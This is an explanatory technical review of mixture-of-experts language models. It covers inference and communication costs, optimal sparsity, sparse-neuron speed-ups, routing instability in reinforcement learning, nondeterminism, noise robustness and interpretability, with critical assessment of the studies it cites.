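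Reading less data doesn't always save a proportional amount of time. A program can read an expert again for every token that needs it, or group the tokens by expert and read each expert once. Lan timed both methods on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with an Nvidia graphics card. For eight consecutive tokens, grouping cut the requested bytes by 64% but the time by only 16%. For two tokens, grouping took about a third longer. Part of the reason is that repeated reads often come from a fast cache on the chip, so avoiding them saves little time.

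The extra reading also makes speculative decoding, a common way to speed up text generation, less effective. In this method, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. A dense model reads its weights once for the whole pass, but an MoE may need to read additional experts for each drafted token. In Lan's test with a real draft model on an Apple chip, ordinary decoding was fastest on 33 of 37 prompts.

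### Moving tokens between chips

A large model's experts are spread across many chips, so in every MoE layer each token's vector has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. Motif 3 uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and eight routed experts per token, so at two bytes per number this is up to 131 kilobytes per token per layer. Erdil gives the link speed of Nvidia's H100 chips as 450 gigabytes per second within a machine and 50 between machines. At those speeds, the transfers in a single layer for 64 tokens on one chip would take about 19 microseconds within a machine or 168 between machines.

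Each exchange also has a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Erdil finds that even for dense models, these delays limit the maximum text generation speed more than memory does.

*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study by three Amazon researchers, found that spreading experts over more chips helped training when the chips were all in one machine, but hurt it when they spanned several. Most transfers between machines took a similar time, but the slowest took a hundred to a thousand times longer, and the other chips had to wait for them to finish.

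Uneven load causes more waiting. Even a perfectly balanced router leaves some chips busier by chance. If eight chips hold 32 experts each and the router sends each of 64 tokens to eight experts, a chip processes 64 token-expert pairs on average, but the busiest typically processes about 75. This adds little time while memory limits speed, because an expert whose weights are already loaded can process a few more tokens in almost no extra time. Over thousands of tokens, chance differences even out, but the imbalance remains if the router consistently sends more tokens to some experts. Arithmetic can limit speed with that many tokens, and a lasting imbalance then adds time.

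### A double penalty when writing text

*The qs Inequality* (Adhinarayanan and Jayasena, 2026) argues that MoEs lose efficiency in two ways when they generate text. Routing splits up the batch, so each weight the chip reads serves fewer tokens. The stored experts also take up memory that could hold the keys and values of more conversations, so the batch has to be smaller.

The two researchers, who work at the chip maker AMD, compare each MoE with a dense model of equal quality. They write $q$ for the number of times more active parameters the dense model needs, and $s$ for the expert ratio $k/E$. If the MoE's feed-forward blocks have $W$ parameters in total, about $sW$ of them are active, so the dense model needs $qsW$. In a batch large enough to use every expert, each model reads all its weights once per step:

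$$\frac{\text{weights the MoE reads}}{\text{weights the dense model reads}} \approx \frac{W}{qsW} = \frac{1}{qs}$$

The MoE therefore reads more than the dense model that matches it whenever $qs < 1$, which is when the MoE has more total parameters. DeepSeek-V3 runs 8 of 256 experts, so with $q = 5$, $qs$ is 0.16 and the MoE reads 6.4 times as much.

This doesn't hold for small batches. According to the batch formula, an MoE with these values reads less than the dense model for batches of up to five tokens and more for larger ones. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena expect such small batches only with contexts of tens of millions of tokens, because they assume a data centre that fills its memory with requests. Someone running a model alone has a batch of one at any context length.

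They then calculated how many tokens per second DeepSeek-V3 and an equivalent dense model could generate on 64 chips whose memory and arithmetic speeds match those of the chip in the first table.

| Context per request (tokens) | MoE batch | Dense batch | Speed advantage of the dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,349 | 34,263 | 2.1 times |
| 16,000 | 1,959 | 2,141 | 5.3 times |
| 128,000 | 244 | 267 | 4.5 times |
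| 4 million | 7 | 8 | 1.3 times |

At the shortest context, the MoE does a tenth of the dense model's arithmetic per token but spends 17 times as long on communication as on its own arithmetic. At 128,000 tokens, it spends six times as long as the dense model on memory access. The two models' batches are nearly the same size, so most of the penalty comes from splitting the batch and little from the lost memory.

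These speeds come from a cost model rather than running systems, and depend heavily on $q$. The value of 5 for $q$ is based on a few older MoEs, including two for which Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate 3.7 and 5.3. They also use the expert ratio where they should use the activation ratio, which makes the dense model too small. Their formula gives Qwen3-235B a dense equivalent of 73 billion parameters, but the model activates about 22 billion parameters per token, and five times that is 110 billion. Correcting this raises $qs$ from 0.31 to about 0.47, so the MoE reads about twice as much as the dense model, not three times as much.

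The inequality also fails to predict one of the paper's own results. For xAI's Grok-1, which runs two of eight experts, $qs$ is 1.25, so the MoE should read less than the dense model. But in the cost model, the dense model is 1.6 times as fast.

Trained models suggest that, in a large batch, a very sparse MoE reads more parameters than a dense model that performs as well. Tian and colleagues' MoE with 17.5 billion parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 6.1 billion, so it would read nearly three times as much. But Li, Xuyang and colleagues found that MoEs with about 20% of their parameters active could beat dense models of the same total size, given the same training compute. A dense model would have to be larger than one of those MoEs to match it, so the MoE would no longer read more.

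### The best sparsity for a real cluster

Training handles far more tokens at once, so reading weights matters less. Sparse models still waste time on communication and on many small multiplications that use a chip poorly. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* measures how much this matters. Its scaling law, based on about 150 training runs with up to 79 billion total parameters, favours the sparsest models tested at every FLOP budget, as described earlier. The paper then replaces the FLOP budget with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of days:

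$$\text{useful FLOPs} = \text{peak FLOPs per second} \times \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed used for arithmetic the model needs. According to the paper's performance model, the sparsest designs on 512 chips take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse, and the narrowest experts take 2.66 times as long as the widest. A slower design processes less text in a fixed time.

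With 256 chips for 20 days, the model predicted to be best has 14.5 billion active parameters, 4.4% of its total, and a utilisation of only 12.4%. A less sparse design would complete 58% more useful FLOPs in the same time but end with a higher loss. Across the budgets tested, the best activation ratio ranged from 3.7% to 8.5%. Kimi K3 is at the bottom of that range at 3.7%, and Mistral Large 4 and Ergo are within it, both at 5.0%.

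The exact range is uncertain. The 20-day prediction involves about 150 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the scaling law. The Amazon researchers also trained four models with 66 to 250 billion parameters. The performance model correctly predicted the order of their utilisation but overestimated the drop for the sparsest one, which reached 84% of the best model's utilisation instead of the predicted 60%. If the performance model generally overestimates this drop, the true optimum could be sparser.

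In the real runs, one model led for much of training when the researchers compared loss at equal FLOPs, but another overtook it much earlier when they compared loss at equal hardware use. The second model had wider experts and was slightly sparser, with 3.4% of its parameters active rather than 4.4%. The runs are therefore better evidence against very narrow experts than against very low activation ratios, and they don't show that a less sparse model wins at equal hardware use.

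### Skipping neurons on real hardware

An expert's weights can be stored together in memory, so a program can skip them all at once, but the neurons that matter for a token are scattered through the weight matrices and change from one token to the next. GPUs are fastest when they read neighbouring numbers and apply the same operation to all of them. *SparseDecoding* (2026) lists the extra costs of irregular zeros: the program has to record where the non-zero values are, look up their addresses, and divide uneven work among the chip's processors. It adds that Nvidia's support for the 2:4 pattern suits large batches better than the small ones common in text generation.

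A regular pattern avoids most of this overhead. *Sparse Fine-tuning for Inference Acceleration of Large Language Models* (2023) permanently removed 16 weights from every block of 32 in a layer. Each original weight then takes an average of 9 bits instead of 16, including one bit that marks whether it was kept. That should allow a speed-up of about 1.77 times, and the measured speed-up was 1.82 times.

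When neurons are skipped, measured speed-ups usually fall short of the theoretical limit, which assumes that time is proportional to the weights used. The table combines results for TEAL, the threshold method described earlier, from *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024) with those from *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026).

| Method | Values skipped | Part timed | Theoretical limit | Measured speed-up |
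|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEAL, GPU | 40% | Whole model | 1.67 | up to 1.53 |
| TEAL, GPU | 50% | Whole model | 2.0 | up to 1.8 |
| Standard gate, GPU | 90% | Feed-forward blocks | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Low-parameter gate, GPU | 90% | Feed-forward blocks | under 10 | 3.31 |
| Standard gate, ordinary processor | 90% | Whole model | under 2.5 | 1.53 |
| Low-parameter gate, ordinary processor | 90% | Whole model | under 10 | 1.88 |

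With a standard gate, the limit is 2.5 because the program, like CATS, always computes the gate in full. A gate with fewer parameters raises that limit. The gain is smaller over the whole model. For example, Park and colleagues' method made an MoE layer up to 2.5 times faster but the whole model only 1.2 times faster.

Batching reduces the savings here too, because the program has to load every neuron that any token in the batch needs. If each token uses a random 10% of the neurons, eight tokens together use 57% and 32 tokens use 97%. *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* therefore describes neuron sparsity as useful mainly when a model generates one token at a time.

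Long contexts shrink the gain further, because reading the stored keys and values takes a growing share of the time. *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026) timed one request at a time, with contexts of 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. Skipping activations saved more time at short contexts, and reading fewer keys and values saved more at long ones. At matched quality, doing both was 14% to 26% faster than the better of the two alone. The apparent speed-up from reading fewer keys and values also depended on the dense baseline, growing about fivefold when the researchers timed the dense model with a slower attention program.

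## Does selecting parts of the network make its behaviour less stable?

Selecting experts makes a model more sensitive to tiny numerical differences than a dense model is. Most of these differences do little harm in ordinary use, but they can make reinforcement learning collapse. But an MoE may handle noisy input better than a dense model does, as long as the router still picks the right experts.

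### When a tiny change swaps an expert

In the four-expert layer from earlier, the router gives experts A, B and C scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 and runs the top two. Raising C's score to 0.99 does not change the output. Raising it to 1.01 puts C ahead of B, so the layer replaces B, which had a weight of 0.27, with C at almost the same weight. The output moves by about 0.27 times the difference between B's and C's outputs. Raising C's score from 0.9999 to 1.0001 would cause the same jump. A dense feed-forward block has no such jumps, because a small enough change in its input always produces a small change in its output.

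The damage depends on how much the two experts differ, as Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, pointed out in an early analysis. To keep the mathematics smooth, they studied a model that runs every expert and uses the router only to set the weights. For two equally weighted experts, routing adds at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,|f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\;\|s_1 - s_2\|$$

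to the output's sensitivity, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the experts' outputs and $s_1$ and $s_2$ their rows in the router. If the experts agree near the boundary, swapping them does no harm. Many swaps in real models may be of this kind, since Li, Jin and colleagues found that the chosen experts in early layers can be almost interchangeable with those ranked just below them. But developers want experts to differ, and the more they differ, the more a swap matters.

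*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the boundaries where experts are swapped by how many experts tie at the cutoff. If inputs had only two dimensions, two-way ties would form lines and three-way ties would be points where lines meet. Within a region of radius $R$, the share of inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of a tie between $n + 1$ experts shrinks in proportion to $(\epsilon/R)^n$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. For small enough $\epsilon$, nearly all inputs close to a boundary are therefore close to a two-way tie. In a large model, $\epsilon$ may have to be very small for this to hold, because a layer with 384 experts, for example, has 127 times as many possible three-way ties as two-way ties.

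The same paper considers an input that drifts at random, like a speck of dust in water. The input almost surely reaches a boundary eventually, and the first one it reaches is a two-way tie. "Eventually" can be a long time, so the bound for a limited time $t$ is more useful:

$$P(\text{boundary reached by time } t) \geq 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the distance to the nearest boundary, measured relative to the strength of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is at least 32% when the typical drift $\sqrt{t}$ equals $r$, and at least 92% when it is ten times $r$. A rounding error is a single small change rather than an endless drift, so it changes a token's expert only if the token was already very close to a boundary.

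### Smoothing the boundary

Tran Huu and colleagues remove the jump by also running experts that score just below the cutoff. They multiply each such expert's share by a factor that rises from 0 at the lower edge of a margin to 1 at the cutoff, then rescale all the weights. The table shows a simple version for the four-expert layer, with a margin of 0.2 and a factor that rises linearly.

| C's score | Weights of A, B and C, top two only | Weights of A, B and C, smoothed |
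|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 0.65, 0.24, 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.20 |
| 1.01 | 0.73, 0, 0.27 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.22 |

With smoothing, the output barely changes when B and C swap places. Smoothing requires extra computation because some tokens now run three experts or more. Training adjusts the margin to keep the average number of experts per token near a target, which was half an expert above the usual number.

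They tested this on language models with 16 experts per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. In one version, they phased out the smoothing during training, so the finished model uses ordinary top-2 routing. The table gives perplexity, averaged over three random seeds, on normal text and on deliberately corrupted text.

| Routing | Experts per token in use | Normal text | Corrupted text |
|---|---|---|---|
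| Top two | 2 | 35.52 | 44.18 |
| Smoothed | 2.5 on average | 34.35 | 42.85 |
| Smoothed, then phased out | 2 | 34.62 | 43.18 |

The smoothed model's loss is 0.033 lower on normal text, but it runs a quarter more experts. The phased-out version is a fairer comparison and keeps about three quarters of the improvement in perplexity. However, its training schedule averaged about 2.3 experts per token, so some of its advantage may come from extra training compute.

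Smoothing doesn't seem to make the finished model less sensitive to corrupted text, because corruption raises perplexity by 24% to 25% in all three versions. The improvement therefore looks like a gain in general quality, probably because a smoother function is easier to train, as the researchers also suggest.

Gains on other tasks were small. Smoothing raised the average score by about half a point on five language-understanding tasks and by 0.6 points on a set of image-classification tasks. For a 5.6-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, the average rose from 54.5 to 55.1, or to 55.0 when the smoothing was phased out.

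### Two programs, two sets of experts

Computers round the result of each operation, so the order of additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 equals 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Different programs add in different orders, so their results differ slightly even for the same model and text. The difference usually stays small in a dense model, but in an MoE it can change which expert is selected.

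Reinforcement learning is vulnerable to inconsistent expert selection because it normally uses two programs. A fast inference program writes the answers, and a training program calculates how to change the parameters to make good answers more likely. The calculation assumes that the model being trained is the one that wrote the answers. If the training program picks different experts from the inference program, it uses the wrong probabilities and adjusts experts that weren't used to write the answer.

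Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured the problem in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active. They had the inference program answer 2,048 maths problems, which produced about 20 million tokens, and ran the same text through the training program. For each token, they took the ratio $r$ of the training program's probability to the inference program's and averaged

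$$r - 1 - \ln r,$$

an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A token contributes nothing if the programs agree, 0.005 if the training program's probability is 10% lower, and 0.31 if it is twice as high.

The average mismatch was 0.00154 for the MoE and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. The two programs disagreed on at least one expert in about 10% of routing decisions, and 94% of tokens had such a disagreement in at least one layer. Most of these disagreements must have very little effect, because the average mismatch was still tiny. The problem comes from a small number of tokens with large mismatches. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE as in the dense model.

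### Replaying the original choices

Ma and colleagues' remedy is Rollout Routing Replay (R3), in which the inference program records which experts it ran. The training program then runs the same experts, even if its own router would have picked others. It still uses its own router's scores to weight the experts' outputs, so the router keeps learning.

Replay reduced the KL divergence from 0.00154 to 0.00075. Both measurements used the same model and text, so about half of the mismatch must have come from routing. The remaining half is close to the dense model's 0.00064, as expected if it comes from the rounding errors that all models share. However, the dense model also differs in ways other than lacking experts.

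The effect on training was large. The table shows results for a fine-tuned version of the same MoE, trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. Truncated importance sampling (TIS), an existing correction, multiplies each token's contribution by a capped ratio of the two programs' probabilities.

| Method | Best average score on four maths tests | Training collapsed at step |
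|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| GRPO with TIS | 66.2 | 105 |
| GRPO with replay | 71.8 | no collapse in 180 steps |
| GRPO with both | 70.1 | no collapse in 180 steps |

Around the time the plain GRPO run collapsed, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also prevented collapses in a second MoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and when the first model was learning to fix software bugs, where it raised the best score from 31.8% to 38.6%. Replay made training about 3% slower. Each score is the best its run reached, which somewhat favours runs that lasted longer, but that bias does not easily explain the collapses.

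Later results are less clear. Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two training systems, one of them their own new system, described in *Relax*. In both, replay reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38%. This is roughly in line with the original halving, because for small differences the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in log-probability. But the model's rewards during training followed the same course with and without replay. The study therefore replicates the reduction in mismatch, but it couldn't test whether replay prevents collapse, because training didn't collapse without it. Replay caused a slowdown of 1.9% in the researchers' own system and 32% in the other.

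A study by Alibaba's Qwen team helps to explain when replay matters. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours to train a 30-billion-parameter MoE. When they made one update per batch of answers, replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve the results, and importance sampling alone worked best and was most stable. Without importance sampling, training collapsed quickly even with replay. This contradicts Ma and colleagues, whose runs with replay alone stayed stable. The Qwen team suggests that those runs were too short, and that its own setup was a harder test because the inference program used only eight bits per number.

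Replay became necessary when they made several updates from each batch. Every update changes the parameters, so by the last one the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers, and its router may choose other experts even if the arithmetic is exact. Replaying the choices that the training program had made before the first update worked best with two updates per batch, but replaying the inference program's choices worked better with four or eight. Routing therefore disturbs reinforcement learning through both rounding and outdated answers, and outdated answers probably matter more when developers try to make many updates from each batch.

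### Discarding answers instead

Replay's drawback, as the Qwen team had already noted, is that it trains a slightly different model from the one that will be used. Suppose the inference program generated a token with experts A and B, but the current router would pick A and C. For that token, replay adjusts B, which the model would no longer run, and does not adjust C.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*, derive this bias formally and propose to discard the answers whose routing has changed most. For each answer and each layer, they calculate the share of all choices that went to each expert, once for the inference program ($u_e$) and once for the training program ($u'_e$). The drift in that layer is

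$$d = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{e} |u_e - u'_e|,$$

and the answer's score is the average over all layers. If 5% of the choices in a layer move from B to C, then $d$ is 0.05. Before each update they drop the 8% of answers with the highest scores, comparing only answers of similar length, and let the current router pick its own experts for the rest. Because the score compares totals, it misses swaps that cancel out, such as one token moving from B to C while another moves from C to B.

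The method was tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with training and answer generation running at the same time, so many answers came from older versions of the model. The table gives accuracy on the AIME maths problems and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.4% | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| GRPO with replay | 68.7% | 53.1% | 53.9% |
| GRPO with TIS | 65.0% | 54.8% | 53.7% |
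| GRPO with TIS and discarding | 71.2% | 59.6% | 53.0% |

Discarding beat TIS by 5.5 points and replay by 4.5, averaged over the two years of AIME. The replay run did not use TIS, so only the comparison with TIS isolates the effect of discarding. The advantage over TIS on AIME was small or absent with one update per batch, but 4 to 6 points with sixteen. This fits the Qwen team's finding that routing matters more when the answers are out of date.

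None of the four methods drops 8% of the answers at random, so part of the gain could come from smaller or cleaner batches in general. AIME also has only 30 problems per year, and the table reports each run's best result. The evidence justifies questioning replay as the default, but doesn't establish which method is better.

### The same prompt, different answers

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Users who want repeatable answers can set the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token, but the same prompt often still produces different answers. *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Lu, 2025) describes a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which Qwen3-235B-A22B answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only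 78 times.

Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation. The size of a server's batches varies with how many people are using the service. Programs add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding errors. A user's answer can therefore depend on other people's requests, although no content from those requests enters the user's text.

Qwen3-235B-A22B is an MoE, but the explanation applies equally to dense models, so the test can't show how much of the variation comes from routing. In the replay experiment, about half of the mismatch came from routing. That is only a rough guide, because the experiment compared two programs rather than one program with different batches, and it measured probabilities rather than finished answers.

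A small effect on single tokens can have a large effect on the whole text, because once one token differs, the text after it usually does too. Errors can build up over a long answer in a similar way.

An MoE's output can also depend on the rest of the batch for reasons other than rounding, and these reasons don't apply to dense models. If each expert can take only a fixed number of tokens, other people's tokens can fill it, and the user's token then skips that expert. The method by Oncescu and colleagues makes the output depend on the batch by design, because it fills a token's lower-ranked expert slots with experts already loaded for other tokens.

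Programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size would remove the variation due to rounding. They would also remove the swaps it causes, because a router that receives identical numbers makes identical choices. According to Zheng and colleagues, operators often switch such programs off to serve more requests per second. Jin, Wang and colleagues add that consistent arithmetic doesn't help with outdated answers in reinforcement learning, because the parameters themselves have changed.

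### Noisy inputs and wrong experts

Blurring a photograph or misspelling a sentence changes the input far more than rounding errors do. Early evidence on changes to the input favoured sparse models. Puigcerver and colleagues cite a finding by Allingham and colleagues that MoEs were more robust than corresponding dense models to natural corruptions of images. In their own experiments, on images altered to fool a model, MoEs were also more robust than dense models with the same compute. The alterations often changed which experts ran, but accuracy didn't fall below that of the dense models, so the experts must overlap a good deal in what they can do. However, the MoEs had more parameters in total, and larger networks tend to be more robust anyway.

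*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (Sun, Nittala and Burkholz, 2026) compares dense and sparse models with equal total parameters. In the paper's theory, each input carries information in only one block of its features, but noise affects all of them. A dense model takes in all the noise because it uses every block, while a sparse model uses only the relevant block and avoids the noise in the others.

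A small case shows the size of the effect. Suppose an input has four features, of which one, chosen at random, holds the value to predict, with a variance of 1. The other three are zero, and every feature also has noise with a variance of 0.25. A dense linear model has to give all four features the same weight, $b$, and its average squared error is

$$(1 - b)^2 + 4 \times 0.25\,b^2.$$

The dense model's lowest error is 0.5, at $b = 0.5$. A sparse model that uses only the feature that matters has noise from that feature alone, so the 4 drops out of the formula. Its best weight is 0.8 and its error is 0.2. The dense model does worse because it has to shrink its weights to reduce noise from features that carry no information.

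This assumes that the router picks the right expert. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz argue that this is nearly achievable when the blocks are clearly separate. If the router picks one of the other three experts, the sparse model's prediction is pure noise and its error rises to 1.16, more than twice the dense model's. The sparse model would still have a lower average error if the router was wrong less than about 31% of the time.

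The worst case is a disturbance that looks like a real signal for another expert. Suppose one of the empty features receives a misleading signal twice as strong as the true one, and the router follows it. The sparse model's error is then about 3.7, compared with 1.5 for the dense model. An expert's narrow focus helps when the routing is right, but here it makes the sparse model ignore the correct feature, which the dense model still uses. The paper's own analysis of misrouting reaches no general conclusion, but it also includes cases in which the dense model performs better.

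The experiments mostly support the filtering effect. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of a small language model, T5-small, and then added strong noise. On three of four tasks, the sparse classifier's performance fell less than that of three dense ones. On the fourth, sorting news articles by topic, it fell by 7.8%, compared with 3.9% for the best dense classifier. The dense classifiers included penalties on large weights, so smaller weights alone don't explain the sparse one's advantage on the other tasks.

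They also compared two image classifiers on photographs with increasing amounts of random noise.

| Model | Active parameters | No noise | Mild noise | Medium noise | Severe noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 307 million | 84.3% | 80.7% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| Mixture of experts | 114 million | 84.8% | 82.4% | 77.9% | 59.7% |

The 13-point gap under severe noise is large for two models that are equally good on clean images, but differences in image size and training could each account for part of it. The MoE used images 384 pixels wide, while the dense model used images 224 pixels wide, and their training recipes also differed.

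Real features don't fall into neat blocks, so the researchers also tested artificial data in which the blocks increasingly overlapped. The sparse classifier stayed 9 to 10 points ahead throughout. But they gave it the correct expert for every input, so the test doesn't show how often noise strong enough to matter would also mislead a real router.

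## Is a sparsely activated network easier to interpret?

An MoE is probably somewhat easier to interpret than a dense model with the same compute per token, but the evidence from real language models is weaker than it first appears. Toy models give a good reason to expect an advantage. The broadest comparison of released models also finds one, but its method favours MoEs, especially the sparsest ones. The most readable networks so far are sparse in a different way, with most of their weights permanently zero, and are very inefficient to train and run.

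### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a network by listing what each neuron responds to often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions.

Researchers call a stored concept a feature and usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's vectors. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to store three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

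| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Later layers can check for A by measuring how far the vector points in A's direction. If only A is present, the reading is 1. If only B is present, the reading is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. When A and B are both present, each wrongly reads 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature independently appears in 10% of inputs, A and B coincide in only 1%, so the layer gains a third feature with few such errors. The value of neuron 1 alone changes with all three features.

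Routing could make this sharing less worthwhile. A neuron reserved for a rare feature uses compute on every token in a dense network, but in an MoE it uses compute only on tokens routed to its expert. Inside an expert, a feature can also interfere only with other features in that expert, so each feature has fewer sources of interference.

### Less superposition in toy models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea on models that only compress and restore lists of numbers. Each number represents a feature and is either zero, with a fixed probability, or a random value between 0 and 1. A router picks the experts for each list, and each chosen expert compresses the list into $m$ numbers, then reconstructs an approximation of the original.

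An expert's weight matrix $W^e$ has one column per feature. The squared length of a column is about 1 if the expert stores that feature fully and 0 if it ignores it, so the sum over all columns roughly counts the stored features. Dividing by $m$ gives the number of features per dimension, which the researchers average over the experts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\|W^e\|^2}{m}$$

Here $p_e$ measures how much the model uses expert $e$. A dense model that stores 40 features in 20 dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 indicates superposition.

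In the main comparison, the lists had 100 features and the dense model had 20 dimensions. The MoEs divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them. The dense model stored the most features per dimension. MoEs with more experts stored fewer, and the MoEs tended to stay near one feature per dimension.

In this test, models with more experts also had narrower ones, with 5, 2 or 1 dimensions each. A single dimension has only two directions, positive and negative, so an expert that narrow has little room for superposition whatever the router does. The experts in released models are hundreds or thousands of neurons wide, so the trend from 4 experts to 20 may be weak evidence about them. The difference between the dense model and the MoE with four experts is better evidence.

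Chaudhari and colleagues suggest in their abstract that MoEs may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance". But in this comparison, the dense model restored the lists better at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew. Superposition made the dense model harder to interpret, but it also let the model store more features and so restore the lists more accurately.

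The two models in this comparison were the same size, but the dense model used all 20 dimensions for every list while the MoE with four experts used five. The researchers also trained much smaller models, with two or three features, in which the dense model was as large as the one expert that ran. Adding experts to these smaller models generally reduced both superposition and loss. The abstract's claim therefore fits an equal-compute comparison better than an equal-size one, although models this small are weak support for a claim about language models.

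Even in toy models, many experts remain hard to interpret. In a further test, the researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no feature cleanly and 387 stored exactly one. On average, the router used each of those 387 experts for 9.6% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained the expert's feature, and 67% of inputs that contained only that feature. When the researchers set the routers' starting values so that each expert began with its own group of features, the number of experts that stored no feature cleanly fell to 335.

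### Finding a concept in a single neuron

Neurons can still be hard to interpret in a network with less superposition, because two features with perpendicular directions can each be spread over the same two neurons. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) therefore tested neurons directly in six MoEs and six dense models in *The Expert Strikes Back*.

They used 58 concepts that a program or an existing label can identify, such as verbs, digits, comments in code, and superscripts in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of it, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that recognise the concept from a model's internal activations. They limited each probe to the 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and non-examples. If one neuron is enough, that neuron is largely dedicated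 to the concept, whereas needing dozens means the model has spread the concept across many neurons.

The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of positive answers that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of true examples found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Probes that used a single neuron often came close to their best possible score on MoE experts but did much worse on dense models. The gap was widest at one neuron and appeared in all four groups of concepts (parts of speech, LaTeX, code and general text). OLMoE, with 7 billion parameters of which 1 billion are active, clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Models with sparser routing tended to score better. For example, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing makes neurons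 more monosemantic, meaning that each comes closer to responding to a single concept.

### Does the test favour experts?

An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each expert's probe on those tokens alone. They acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting by that point. If a neuron responds to both superscripts and Spanish verbs, but its expert never receives Spanish verbs, the neuron appears to respond only to superscripts. This is partly an advantage, because the ambiguity never arises in practice. But the dense model's neurons had to distinguish superscripts from everything else, which is a harder test.

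The filter can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. A probe that labels every token an example has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of examples, $p$, so its F1 score is $2p/(1+p)$. That score is 0.67 when half the tokens are examples, as in the dense models' data, but would be 0.95 if 90% of the tokens that reach an expert were examples. An expert that receives almost nothing but punctuation could therefore appear to have an excellent punctuation neuron when the high score is due to the router's selection of tokens. The paper describes no step that restores the balance.

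Selecting the best probe is a separate problem. For each concept, the researchers reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert anywhere in an MoE. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. An MoE has far more candidates than a dense model, and their scores are noisier because each expert has fewer tokens to test on.

The table shows how large this effect could be. The number of candidates comes from the models' designs. The number of test tokens assumes an even load and that, as in the paper, a quarter of the data is held back. The last column is a hypothetical calculation that assumes every probe's true accuracy is 80% and errors are independent.

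| Model | Expert ratio | Candidates | Test tokens per candidate | Typical best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | n/a | 32 layers | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral | 25% | 256 experts | 312 | 86% |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 experts | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 experts | 78 | 95% |

All the probes in this example are equally good, yet selection alone reproduces the study's ranking, including the apparent benefit of sparser routing. The real bias could be smaller, because the probes' errors are not independent and the study measured F1 instead of accuracy. Choosing the best expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would have removed the bias, but the paper describes no such third set. Its appendices contain no control for the filtering or the selection. They include a baseline that simulates random experts, but only for a different measure, which is how specialised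 the experts are.

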